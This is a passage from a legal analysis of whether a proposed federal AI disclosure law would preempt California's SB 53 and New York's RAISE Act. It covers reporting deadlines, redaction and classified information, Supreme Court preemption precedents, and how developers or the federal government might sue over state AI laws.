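By 9:00 a.m. on March 4, the developer can send all three offices one report containing everything any of the three laws requires. California would receive its copy 12 days early, which SB 53 does not forbid. If the developer does not yet fully understand the accident, it can correct the report later. New York's law allows amended reports, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and the Under Secretary's reporting channel would have to allow them too.

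The federal text is slightly unclear because its 72-hour duty applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent danger. A developer might argue that its call to the police replaces the report to the Under Secretary. But a careful developer would do both, and nothing prevents that.

The reporting periods can also start at different times. Suppose nobody is in imminent danger, and the developer learns of the loss of control on March 1 but does not hear about the injury until 9:00 a.m. on March 3. The federal deadline is still March 4, because the test statute does not require an injury. The state duties begin only when the developer knows that someone was hurt, so New York's deadline moves to 9:00 a.m. on March 6 and California's to March 18. A full report to all the required recipients by March 4 would satisfy all three laws.

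### Permission to redact is not a duty to withhold

A developer can obey both laws by sending the fullest report by the earliest deadline, unless federal law forbids it to include something or to tell one of the recipients. The test statute forbids neither. Under Section 4, a developer "may" redact what it publishes and "may" postpone a report on a confidential deployment. The section requires the Under Secretary to limit access to incident reports, but it does not require developers to keep those incidents secret from anyone else.

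Suppose a developer wants to redact details of its internal approval process. The test statute permits this because the details count as "risk-prevention mechanisms," but they fit none of California's grounds for redaction. The developer can obey both laws by publishing the details. In *Albrecht*, the Court noted that it has refused to find impossibility where one government permits what the other restricts or prohibits.

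Even if a developer could obey both laws, the federal law might still displace the state one. The Court cited *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996) for this point. In that case, federal law let national banks sell insurance in small towns and Florida law forbade it. A bank could have obeyed both laws by selling no insurance, but the Court still held that Florida's law was an obstacle to the federal one. A developer that wanted to keep its redactions would have to make a similar argument and show that Congress meant to protect its choice to redact.

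### Information that other federal laws keep secret

Real contradictions are more likely to come from federal secrecy laws outside the test statute. A developer might operate a model on a classified military network, where even the fact that the model failed is classified. Export rules can require a license before a company shares certain technical data with a foreign national, even inside the United States. The FBI can demand some records through a national security letter and forbid the company from revealing the demand.

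The state redaction rules already remove most of the conflict for documents that developers publish, because they allow redactions to protect national security or comply with federal law. A developer that deletes a classified paragraph from its framework obeys both state and federal law, so a court would have no conflict on which to base preemption.

Obeying both laws is harder with the confidential filings, because the redaction rules cover published documents, while incident reports and internal-use summaries go to state offices. California's public records exemption for these filings does not authorize a state official to read classified material. California's law requires officials to "strongly consider" national security risks before they pass reports on. New York's office may send incident reports to other government bodies at its discretion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY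 Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In either state, the developer would already have made the unlawful disclosure by filing.

A developer can often omit what federal law keeps secret and still file an adequate report. In *Albrecht*, the Court asked whether federal law prohibited "any and all" warnings that would satisfy state law. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to show that federal law forbade every report the state would accept. If a classified software flaw caused the chemical plant accident, the developer could report the date, the injury and the loss of control without describing the flaw. A national security letter would be even less of a problem, since it would forbid the developer to mention the FBI's demand but not to report the accident.

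If the whole incident is classified, no such report is possible. The state could argue that the developer should ask the military to declassify it, but that argument is weak under *Mensing* because the decision would depend on a federal agency's judgment. The state could also argue that the developer should have turned down the military contract. That is less drastic than leaving the market, so *Bartlett* does not settle the point. But the company in *Bartlett* would only have had to stop selling one drug, and the Court still refused to count that as compliance, so the developer would probably win.

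The victory would be narrow because federal law displaces state law only "to the extent of any conflict", as the Court noted in *Mensing*, quoting *Crosby*. The developer would be excused from reporting the classified incident but would still have to report others. In California, SB 53's exception for federal contracts might make preemption unnecessary. New York has no such exception, so a dispute there is more likely to depend on impossibility. Either way, the conflict would come from the classification rules, so it would exist even if Congress never passed a disclosure law.

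A federal official's informal request for silence would be much weaker. If the Under Secretary emailed a developer asking it not to tell New York about an accident, the developer would have to identify a law that authorized the Under Secretary to forbid the report. Sections 2 to 4 grant no such power.

### Fixed forms and required statements

A regulation could create a contradiction that the statute does not. Section 3 would let the Under Secretary prescribe the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for federal reports. Suppose a regulation required every model report to use a fixed form with no space for additional information, and California required something that the form left out. The developer could still obey both laws by publishing the federal form and putting California's information in a second document, though this would take more work.

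*Mensing* suggests how a federal form could prevent a developer from obeying both laws. The generic manufacturers could not send doctors a separate letter because the FDA treated such letters as labeling, which had to be consistent with the approved label. If the Under Secretary required everything a developer published about a model's risks to match the federal form, a second document that differed from it would break federal law. But that regulation would be open to challenge, because section 3 authorizes rules about publications and reports "required under sections 4 and 5", and a document that only California requires is not one of them. Under *Albrecht*, a regulation that went beyond the Under Secretary's authority could not displace state law.

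Federal law might also require a statement that a state considers misleading. For example, a regulation might make developers report whether each model exceeded a risk threshold on a federal test. A model could stay below the threshold even though the developer's own experiments revealed a serious danger that the test missed. If the developer published only the federal result, California might accuse it of misleading the public about catastrophic risk.

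The developer could avoid this by stating that the result comes from the federal test and publishing its own findings beside it, or in a separate document if the form had no room. SB 53 also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The two laws would contradict each other only if the federal regulation required the developer to give an assurance it knew was false and barred it from correcting that assurance. That is unlikely, because the test statute bans knowingly inaccurate statements in model reports.

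A more realistic conflict could arise from secrecy. If a developer removed a classified danger from its risk summary, the remaining text might make the model look safer than it is. Marking the redaction would usually prevent that impression. If the developer had to keep the redaction itself secret, it could rely on the good-faith exemption and, if that failed, argue that it could not obey both laws.

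### The cost of filing three times

Having to file three reports on one accident does not make compliance impossible, though developers may reasonably object on policy grounds that it wastes time engineers should spend dealing with the danger. The Florida growers could satisfy California by leaving their avocados on the trees longer, and the Court did not treat that delay as a conflict between the two laws. It sent back for a new trial their separate claim that California's rule unreasonably burdened interstate commerce. A developer might bring a similar claim under the Constitution's Commerce Clause, but it would not be a preemption claim.

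The extra cost may also be modest. The developer in the chemical plant example needs to write only one thorough account and send it to three recipients. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that New York's closer alignment with California could make complying in several states somewhat easier. If the state regulators accepted federal reporting as a substitute, the developer would have even less to file.

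A much harsher state rule could be impossible to meet without conflicting with federal law. If New York demanded a complete technical explanation of every accident within an hour, probably no developer could comply, even if Congress had never legislated. Federal law could preempt that rule on grounds of impossibility only if it forbade something the rule required.

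## What earlier federal disclosure statutes did to state law

*Geier*, *Wyeth* and *Williamson* concerned the design or labeling of a product, while a frontier AI disclosure law would mostly make companies register, publish and report. Congress has passed disclosure laws before, on foreign nationals, corporate takeovers and dangerous chemicals, and some states had their own rules in each area. Courts upheld some of those state rules and struck down others, largely depending on what the duty did. Some duties only added information, while others delayed something federal law left people free to do, contradicted a message a federal agency had chosen, or punished false statements to a federal agency.

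### When a state only asks for more information

One of the most helpful cases for California is *Savage v. Jones* (1912). The federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned misleading labels and had no clause preempting state law. Indiana also required sellers of animal feed to print the ingredients on the package. Marion Savage, a Minnesota manufacturer, objected that Congress had chosen not to make producers of proprietary foods reveal their formulas. The Supreme Court upheld Indiana's law because Congress had limited only what the federal act required and had not stopped states from requiring more.

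In *Hines*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted *Savage* in support of the obstacle test, but this time the state lost. The majority had two main reasons for treating the registration of foreign nationals differently.

One was foreign affairs, since a single state's mistreatment of foreign nationals could draw the whole country into a dispute or even a war. The majority wrote that once Congress has enacted a complete scheme in this field, states may not even "complement" it or add "auxiliary regulations". It tied this rule to the federal government's superior authority over foreign relations. Taken out of that context, the quoted words would defeat almost any state disclosure duty.

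The other reason was personal liberty. For years members of Congress had introduced bills with requirements much like Pennsylvania's, and opponents had compared them to the espionage systems of other countries. The 1940 act left out the identity card and punished only people who willfully failed to register. Pennsylvania could jail people for not carrying a card, so it imposed burdens that Congress had deliberately avoided.

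Foreign affairs therefore explains why the Court would not tolerate even a harmless addition, but it doesn't explain the whole decision. The argument about burdens Congress had rejected could work in other fields, and it resembles the argument that won *Geier*. If the record showed that Congress had considered a particular disclosure and dropped it to protect someone, a developer could cite *Hines* against a state that required it. But the majority also stressed that registration affected the freedom of human beings, and contrasted it with state food laws "regulating the labels on cans". A company that must publish a safety report is much closer to the food manufacturer's position.

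Three justices dissented. Justice Harlan Stone pointed out that about nineteen states had registration laws or local ordinances and that Congress must have known about them. He saw no reason to think Congress had repealed them by saying nothing. Registering twice seemed to him no worse than filing separate state and federal income tax returns. His warning against "vague inferences as to what Congress might have intended" resembles the modern Court's warning about freewheeling inquiries, and California would probably quote both.

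*Hines* also shows that a preemption claim can arise during a lawsuit. A lower court had already blocked Pennsylvania's law on other grounds when Congress passed the federal act, and the Supreme Court applied the new act to the pending appeal. A developer already challenging SB 53 for another reason could add a preemption claim if Congress passed a disclosure law.

A more recent ruling concerns California's climate disclosure laws. SB 253 requires large companies that do business in the state to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. Business groups argued that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, displaced both. In February 2025 a federal judge in Los Angeles dismissed that claim. The judge found it premature for SB 253 because California had not yet written the necessary regulations. For SB 261, which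 requires companies to describe risks but does not limit their emissions, the judge rejected it.

The ruling gives some support to the view that a duty to disclose differs from a duty to change the underlying conduct, but it is a weak precedent for AI. The Clean Air Act mainly limits pollution, so the judge did not have to compare a state reporting scheme with a similar federal one.

### Chemical hazards and the approval of state plans

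A savings clause in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the main federal law on workplace safety, lets states regulate any safety issue that has no federal standard. Once the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has set a standard on an issue, a state that wants to take over regulating it must submit a plan to the Secretary of Labor for approval.

New Jersey passed a right-to-know law without getting that approval. The law required employers to complete a workplace survey and an environmental survey of their hazardous substances. The surveys went to state agencies, the county health department and the local police and fire departments, and anyone could request a copy in writing. An OSHA standard already required manufacturers to tell their workers about hazardous chemicals.

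The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, examined the law section by section in the decision published as the Environmental Law Reporter's *New Jersey State Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey* (1985). It reached different results for different duties:

- **Workplace surveys:** Federal law displaced this duty for manufacturers. Other employers still had to complete the survey, because no federal standard covered them.
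- **Environmental surveys:** All employers, including manufacturers, still had to complete these. OSHA's authority covered the safety of workers, and these surveys informed agencies that protect the public.
- **State lists of hazardous substances:** These survived even though the federal standard relied mainly on manufacturers and importers to identify hazards. The judges thought that the two lists could coexist comfortably.

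After *Hughey*, a New Jersey factory had to report a solvent on the state's environmental list in its environmental survey, but the state could not make it complete a workplace survey covering a powder listed only as a danger to workers. The judges reasoned that when the state listed a substance only as a workplace hazard, its main concern was worker safety, which the federal standard already covered for manufacturers.

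The businesses also complained about the burden of complying with several laws, which OSHA had said its standard was meant to reduce. The court answered that an added burden alone did not make a state law contrary to what Congress wanted. The history of the 1970 act did not suggest that Congress was much concerned about the cost of overlapping rules. A developer with the same complaint would therefore need evidence that Congress itself, not just an agency, wanted to reduce duplication.

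New Jersey also required labels on containers of hazardous substances. In 1985 the court could not decide whether the environmental labels would interfere with the federal ones, because the parties still disputed the facts. The Environmental Law Reporter's *New Jersey Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey* (1989) records that the court later held that federal law generally did not preempt the state's labeling rules. Meanwhile, a trial court had relied extensively on the 1985 *Hughey* decision when it rejected most of the claims in a challenge to Pennsylvania's right-to-know law (Third Circuit, 1986).

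The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992) depended on the approval system. Illinois required licenses for certain workers at hazardous waste sites. A crane operator needed 4,000 hours of experience, or about 500 working days, while OSHA required three days of supervised field experience. Illinois had no approved plan. It argued that it needed approval only to replace the federal rules, not to add to them.

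The Court ruled against Illinois, 5 to 4. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of the five, inferred preemption from how the act's parts fit together. If states could always add rules that did not conflict with federal ones, the savings clause for issues without a federal standard would have been pointless. States could also have called their rules supplements to avoid the conditions for approval, which required a standard affecting interstate commerce to meet "compelling local conditions" and not unduly burden that commerce.

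Congress had also given states a financial reason to seek approval. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the federal government could pay up to 90% of the cost of developing a state plan and up to half the cost of running an approved program. States could regulate workplace safety, but only under a federally approved plan. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the statute expressly preempted the Illinois rules, so only four justices endorsed the implied preemption reasoning.

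*Gade* therefore fits the test statute poorly, because Congress created no approval process for states to bypass. If a later version of the bill let the Under Secretary approve state disclosure programs, states without approval would be in a much worse position, even if the bill never mentioned preemption.

Illinois had argued that its licenses protected the public as well as workers. But all five justices in the majority agreed that a state law counts as workplace regulation if it regulates workplace safety directly, substantially and specifically, whatever its other purposes. Traffic and fire safety laws would generally not be preempted, because they treat workers as members of the public.

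That test may weaken parts of *Hughey*, which relied partly on New Jersey's main purpose. The environmental surveys would probably survive because they provide information to public agencies and do not regulate how anyone works. The labels are a harder case because workers handle the containers and read them.

### When disclosure delays a takeover

A company can take over another by making a tender offer, a public offer to buy its shareholders' shares at a stated price. The Williams Act of 1968 requires the bidder to disclose who it is, where its money comes from and what it plans to do with the company, so that shareholders can decide whether to sell. The act became part of an older securities statute whose savings clause preserved the authority of state securities regulators "insofar as it does not conflict" with federal law.

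Illinois's own takeover law required a bidder to notify the state and the target company 20 business days before the offer took effect. During that time the bidder could not communicate the offer to shareholders, but the target's managers could campaign against it. The state could hold a hearing with no deadline for completion, and managers who controlled enough shares could demand one. Illinois could then block an offer it considered unfair.

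In January 1979 a company called MITE offered to buy the shares of Chicago Rivet & Machine, an Illinois manufacturer. It complied with the federal Williams Act but ignored Illinois's takeover law, and asked a federal court to declare the state law invalid. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), three members of the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the Williams Act preempted the Illinois law's notice period, hearings and fairness review.

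Justice Byron White, who wrote for the three, found that Congress had wanted to inform shareholders without favoring either the bidder or the target's managers. An early version of the bill required 20 days' advance notice. A later one reduced this to a confidential filing five days before the offer, and Congress removed even that before passing the act. Members had heard that delay could hurt a bidder when time was short, and Illinois's law brought the delay back. White also objected to the fairness review because it let Illinois make a decision that Congress wanted informed investors to make themselves.

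The preemption analysis depended on who received the information first, how long the bidder had to wait and who made the final decision. Illinois also required some facts that federal law did not, but none of the objections was to the amount of information.

The preemption reasoning has limited authority because only three justices adopted it. Justices Lewis Powell and John Paul Stevens doubted that Congress's decision to stay neutral in its own law stopped states from helping managers. Justice O'Connor saw no need to decide the question, and the other three justices thought the case was moot. A majority struck down the Illinois law under the Commerce Clause instead.

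Five years later, in *CTS Corp. v. Dynamics Corp. of America* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Indiana takeover law. The law barred a buyer whose purchase would take it past 20%, a third or half of a company's voting power from voting the newly acquired shares unless a majority of the disinterested shareholders agreed. The buyer could demand a shareholder meeting for that vote within 50 days if it paid for the meeting. Dynamics already owned 9.6% of CTS and was bidding for enough shares to reach 27.5%.

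The lower courts followed the *MITE* plurality and held the Indiana law preempted. A federal regulation required offers to stay open for at least 20 business days, and the court of appeals thought Indiana had in effect extended the wait to 50 days. The Supreme Court reversed. Powell, now writing for the majority, said that the *MITE* plurality did not bind the Court, but that Indiana's law would not be preempted even under the plurality's reasoning.

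| | Illinois law in *MITE* | Indiana law in *CTS* |
|---|---|---|
| Communication with shareholders | Managers could campaign while the bidder had to stay silent | Neither side had an advantage |
| Delay | 20 business days, then possibly a hearing with no deadline | A vote within 50 days if the bidder asked for one |
| Who judged the offer | A state official could block it as unfair | Shareholders voted as a group |

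The majority did not accept that Indiana had imposed a 50-day delay. A bidder could still buy shares on the first day federal law allowed, or make its offer conditional on winning the vote. Even if the law caused some delay, only an unreasonable one would conflict with the Williams Act, and 50 days was shorter than a 60-day period Congress had used in the act. A federal minimum waiting period therefore did not guarantee that companies could act as soon as it ended.

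Indiana could draw on tradition, since states create corporations and have long decided how their shareholders vote. Powell observed that the bidder's theory would also threaten familiar state rules, such as those that let companies elect only some of their directors each year. He reasoned that Congress would have said so if it had wanted to displace all of those rules. California and New York, whose frontier AI laws date from 2025, could use what he wrote about delay but could not point to a comparable tradition.

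### A true warning that undercut a federal one

A developer's strongest recent precedent may be a decision of the California Supreme Court. Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires companies to warn people about chemicals, including nicotine, that the state has listed as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Paul Dowhal sued SmithKline Beecham and other companies for selling nicotine patches and gum without the warning.

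The warning would have been accurate, but the FDA did not want it on those products because it feared that a blunt warning would scare pregnant smokers away from patches and gum. Some would then keep smoking, the agency feared, which it considered more dangerous for the baby. It had chosen more careful wording that advised women to try quitting without nicotine products but said the products were believed to be safer than smoking.

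In *Dowhal v. SmithKline Beecham Consumer Healthcare* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a Proposition 65 warning. The federal statute expressly preempted many state labeling rules for nonprescription drugs but exempted Proposition 65. Following *Geier*, the court decided that the exemption protected the warning only from the express preemption clause. Federal law could still preempt it because the warning conflicted with the FDA's policy.

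The court limited its reasoning in a way that helps states. It explained that in most cases a federal warning and a Proposition 65 warning would both inform consumers, and a difference in wording would not matter. The nicotine warning was unusual because the FDA wanted to tell women about a risk without driving them toward a greater one. A developer relying on *Dowhal* would have to show that a federal official had chosen a particular message for a similar reason and that the state's addition would make the message less effective. Under the test statute, the developer rather than the Under Secretary writes the risk assessment, so such a message would have to come from a later regulation.

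A court today might also examine the FDA's action more closely, because the agency set out its position in a letter, which might not be enough under *Albrecht*. *Dowhal* also does not bind federal courts, where a developer would be more likely to sue.

### False statements to a federal agency

State law can also conflict with a federal disclosure scheme by punishing people who abuse it. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients blamed their injuries on bone screws that surgeons had put in their spines. The FDA had twice refused to clear the manufacturer's device for spinal use. With help from Buckman, a consulting company, the manufacturer then split the device into its parts and got clearance to use them in arm and leg bones. The patients sued Buckman under state law, arguing that it had lied to the FDA about the intended use and that the screws would otherwise not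 have reached the market.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Buckman, though two justices did so for narrower reasons. The federal statute on medical devices had an express preemption clause, but the Court did not rely on it. The majority reasoned that federal law governs a company's dealings with a federal agency from start to finish, so states have no traditional role there and the presumption against preemption does not apply. The FDA could investigate and punish fraud itself, and it needed freedom to decide how harshly to respond. If state juries could second-guess the filings, companies might send the agency large numbers of documents it did not need or want.

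The majority emphasized that the patients' claims depended entirely on the federal filing requirements. The patients did not claim that the manufacturer had designed the screws badly, or that Buckman had lied to them or their doctors. A company accused of misleading the public can therefore rely much less on *Buckman*, even if it made the same false statement to a federal agency.

Michigan law protected a drug company from many injury claims unless it had deceived the FDA to get its drug approved. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether *Buckman* prevented patients from using that exception when the FDA had not found fraud. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Warner-Lambert v. Kent* (2008) but split 4 to 4, leaving the disagreement unresolved.

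### Sorting the state duties by what they did

The table groups the duties by their main practical effect. For *Hughey*, it separates the two surveys because the court treated them differently.

| Effect of the state duty | Case and duty | What the federal statute said about state law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added information | *Savage*: feed ingredients | No preemption clause | Survived |
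| Added information | *Hughey*: environmental surveys | States free where no federal standard exists; otherwise they need an approved plan | Survived |
| Added information | *Hughey*: workplace surveys by manufacturers | Same | Preempted |
| Added information and police checks | *Hines*: registration and identity cards | Silent | Preempted |
| Delayed or blocked an act | *MITE*: notice, hearings and fairness review | Savings clause for state rules that do not conflict | Preempted, according to three justices |
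| Delayed or blocked an act | *CTS*: shareholder vote | Same | Survived |
| Delayed or blocked an act | *Gade*: licenses for workers | States free where no federal standard exists; otherwise they need an approved plan | Preempted |
| Contradicted a federal message | *Dowhal*: nicotine warning | Express clause with an exemption for Proposition 65 | Preempted |
| Policed federal filings | *Buckman*: fraud on the FDA | Express clause that the Court did not rely on | Preempted |

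Savings clauses are a poor predictor of these results. Indiana won in *CTS* under the same clause that had not persuaded three justices in *MITE*, and the exemption for Proposition 65 did not save the nicotine warning. Indiana's feed law survived without any savings clause.

The effect of the duty is a better guide. States that only added information usually had the stronger case, and the two exceptions had special explanations. *Hines* involved foreign affairs and police checks on individuals, and New Jersey had required workplace surveys from manufacturers without the federal approval that the statute called for. For delays, it mattered how long they lasted and whether the state could stop the act altogether. The last two categories are less certain because each rests on a single case about the FDA, which reviews products before companies can sell them. An office that only receives reports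 might have less of a federal decision to protect.

A disclosure duty can also belong to more than one category. The notice that Illinois required in *MITE* gave the target company information, but it made the bidder wait while its opponents campaigned. If a state required an AI developer to publish a safety report on the day it released a model, the duty would mainly add information. If the state required the developer to publish the report and then wait three weeks before releasing the model, the developer could argue that the state was delaying a release that Congress had left developers free to make.

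## Who would bring the case and how today's judges would approach it

A developer that thinks federal law has displaced a state duty still has to get the argument before a judge. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes four ways to do that with a state AI law:

1. The state sues a developer for violating its law, and the developer raises preemption as a defense.
2. The developer sues the state official who enforces the law and asks for an injunction, here a court order to stop enforcing it.
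3. Another state sues, if it can show that the law injures it or perhaps its residents.
4. The United States sues the state or one of its officials.

In the first three, the Justice Department could file a brief supporting preemption. Until a court ruled, the developer would have to keep obeying the state law.

### A developer's right to sue

Most developers would probably sue first rather than wait for California to act. A company that waited would risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation and would probably end up in state court, because a defendant generally cannot move a case to federal court just because its defense rests on federal law. Federal judges also often refuse to interrupt a state penalty suit that is already under way. A developer could still win in state court, since a California trial judge would have to follow *Dowhal*, the nicotine patch decision, in which the company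 won.

California is willing to sue. In November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If a federal disclosure law were in force, a company facing such a suit could argue that the law preempts any claim that overlaps with it.

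A developer that sued before the state did would have to name an official as the defendant, because states are generally immune from private suits in federal court. *Ex parte Young* (1908) allows a suit to block an invalid law if the official has the power to enforce it and the threat of enforcement is credible. For SB 53, the defendant would be the attorney general.

In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), the Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that the Supremacy Clause does not itself give companies a right to bring such suits. Many lawyers had thought it did. Companies that cared for disabled Medicaid patients had sued Idaho officials for paying them less than federal law required. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the clause determines which law judges apply when state and federal law clash, but not who may enforce federal law in court. The right to an injunction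 comes from equity, a body of judge-made rules about court orders, and Congress can take that right away expressly or by implication.

In *Armstrong*, the Court found that Congress had ruled out private suits in equity to enforce Medicaid's payment standard. The statute let a federal official withhold money from a state that broke the rules, and the standard was so broad that judges could hardly apply it.

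California might argue that the test statute also excludes private suits, since it leaves enforcement to the U.S. Attorney General and state attorneys general. That argument looks weak because the Idaho companies wanted to make a state carry out a federal program, while a developer would be asking a court to protect it from a state penalty. Scalia recognized in his opinion that courts had long granted injunctions to people who claimed that federal law shielded them from state regulation. The test statute would need much clearer restrictions to end those suits.

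### The United States as plaintiff

The federal government can sue a state without relying on *Ex parte Young*, because state immunity does not bar suits by the United States. In recent years it has sued Texas and Iowa over immigration laws and Missouri over a law that declared federal gun regulations invalid. Like any plaintiff, it has to show that the state law injures it. Ropes & Gray thought judges might examine that closely in an AI case, because the President conceded in his order on state AI laws that no national standard existed. If Congress passed a disclosure statute, the government could point to its interest in protecting that law.

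The federal government's opinion would probably matter whether it sued or only filed a brief, but would not settle the case. The Supreme Court agreed with the government about preemption in *Geier* and *Williamson* and disagreed with it in *Wyeth* and *Hencely*. An administration could also take the state's side. If the Under Secretary told a court that California's reports caused no trouble, a developer would struggle to prove that they obstructed the federal scheme.

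### When the case would be ready

A court will not decide a claim until it is ripe, meaning that the dispute is concrete enough to resolve and that waiting would cause real hardship. *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) shows how a single lawsuit can be partly ripe. Two utilities challenged California's limits on new nuclear power plants. One provision stopped new plants until the state found that the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of the waste. The Court ruled on that provision because the question was mainly legal and the utilities could not sensibly spend millions of dollars planning a plant without an answer. Another provision called for a case-by-case decision about temporary storage, and the Court found that challenge premature because nobody knew how the state would decide.

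The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably divide in the same way. A challenge to California's existing incident deadline would be ripe once the federal reporting duty was in force, but a challenge to a rule that New York's new office might write in 2028 would not be. The framework duties are harder to place because the federal framework would not be due until a year after enactment. A developer could argue that it had to start preparing both documents at once. The state could reply that the Under Secretary had not yet written the federal minimums, so nobody could tell whether the two would conflict.

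### What an injunction requires

Lawsuits take years, so a developer would normally ask for a preliminary injunction to block the state duty in the meantime. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it would have to show four things:

- It is likely to win.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
- The balance of hardships favors it.
- An injunction would serve the public interest.

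Irreparable harm is harm that a court cannot put right later. Once a developer publishes details of a safeguard, they cannot be made secret again, whereas a confidential report to a California office does less lasting damage because few people see it. The developer could also argue that its compliance costs are irreparable because the state is immune from suits for damages, an argument that some judges accept.

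Delay can defeat a request for a preliminary injunction. Minnesota banned technology that generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary pictures, with penalties of $500,000 per violation from August 1, 2026. According to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a case page on the litigation tracker AI Challenge Watch, Elon Musk's company xAI sued on July 27 and requested an emergency order two days later, nearly three months after the ban was signed. The judge refused that order and in September denied a preliminary injunction, mainly because of the delay and the lack of irreparable harm. xAI appealed. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that the judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of hardships heavily favored the state.

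That suit relied on the First Amendment, but a judge would ask the same questions in a preemption case. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but a developer could fairly say it had no preemption claim until Congress acted. If the developer then waited several months to sue, a judge might doubt that it urgently needed protection. The state would also have a strong public safety argument on incident reports, because an injunction might keep officials from learning about a dangerous model.

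A victory might protect only the company that sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the authority to issue injunctions broader than needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief. If one developer won an order against California's attorney general, its competitors might have to bring their own suits or wait for an appeals court to set a precedent.

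### The December 2025 executive order

President Donald Trump signed an order on December 11, 2025, that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and told several agencies to act against state laws. As Ropes & Gray summarize it, the order gave these instructions:

- **Justice Department:** create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- **Commerce Department:** publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and set conditions under which states with such laws could lose some broadband funding.
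- **Federal Communications Commission:** consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- **Federal Trade Commission:** explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices displaces state laws that require changes to truthful AI output.
- **White House advisers:** draft legislation to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

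An internal memo then set up the task force under the Attorney General or an appointee, with members from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and the offices of two other senior officials, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Commerce's review was due by March 11, 2026. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the order named only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The order's instruction about compelled disclosures could still cover a law like SB 53.

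Opposition came from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that "an executive order can't block states", and Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that only Congress could preempt state laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC was still making a similar case a year later (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

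The critics are right about the order itself, because a presidential policy is not among the kinds of law the Supremacy Clause makes supreme. President George W. Bush once issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not override Texas's rules on criminal appeals, because neither a treaty nor Congress had given him that power. Creating the task force did not displace any state law either, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*.

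EPIC's point about agencies needs qualifying because a regulation can preempt state law if Congress authorized it. The communications commission would have to find such authority for a disclosure standard. One provision lets it preempt state rules that prevent companies from offering telecommunications services, but Ropes & Gray note that the order does not explain how that provision would extend to AI. The President can also sometimes displace state law through an agreement with another country. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held that agreements on Holocaust-era claims preempted a California law requiring insurers to disclose old policies. That precedent is unfavorable to a California disclosure law, but the ruling depended on foreign affairs and a long practice of settling such claims by executive agreement.

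If Congress passed the test statute, the order would still not be law, and it would be poor evidence of what Congress wanted, since Congress did not write it. But the task force would then have a federal disclosure statute to base a lawsuit on.

### Suits against state AI laws so far

A federal court has already found one state AI law preempted, but under an express preemption clause. In August 2025, in a suit brought by the social network X and others, Judge John Mendez in Sacramento ruled against California's AB 2655, which required large online platforms to remove or label certain deceptive AI-generated election content. He held that the law conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post and forbids states to impose liability inconsistent with that protection. X made the same argument in a 2025 suit against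 Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes. Section 230 would be of little help to a developer challenging SB 53, because a safety framework is the company's own statement, not a user's post.

The main suits since the executive order have relied heavily on other parts of the Constitution. xAI sued over Colorado's law on April 9, 2026, and the federal government moved to join the suit later that month. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), this was apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

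The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law that requires companies to guard against discrimination by automated systems. The department argued that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause by making AI companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some discrimination that promotes diversity. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) described the case as a new battleground over AI developers' free speech rights. Free speech and equal protection claims do not depend on a federal AI statute, which may explain why the government began with the Constitution.

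xAI has also challenged a California AI transparency law, and AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Joins xAI Colorado AI Law Challenge* (2026) lists that case under a heading saying that the law was upheld. A developer suing over SB 53 might combine both kinds of argument: that the First Amendment forbids California to compel the disclosure, and that federal law displaces the duty. If it won on the First Amendment, the same reasoning might endanger the federal duty too, so a company that liked the federal law would have a reason to lead with preemption.

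### Thomas's objection to obstacle preemption

The developer would need a judge who accepts obstacle preemption. Justice Thomas rejects that doctrine, for reasons he set out in *Wyeth*.

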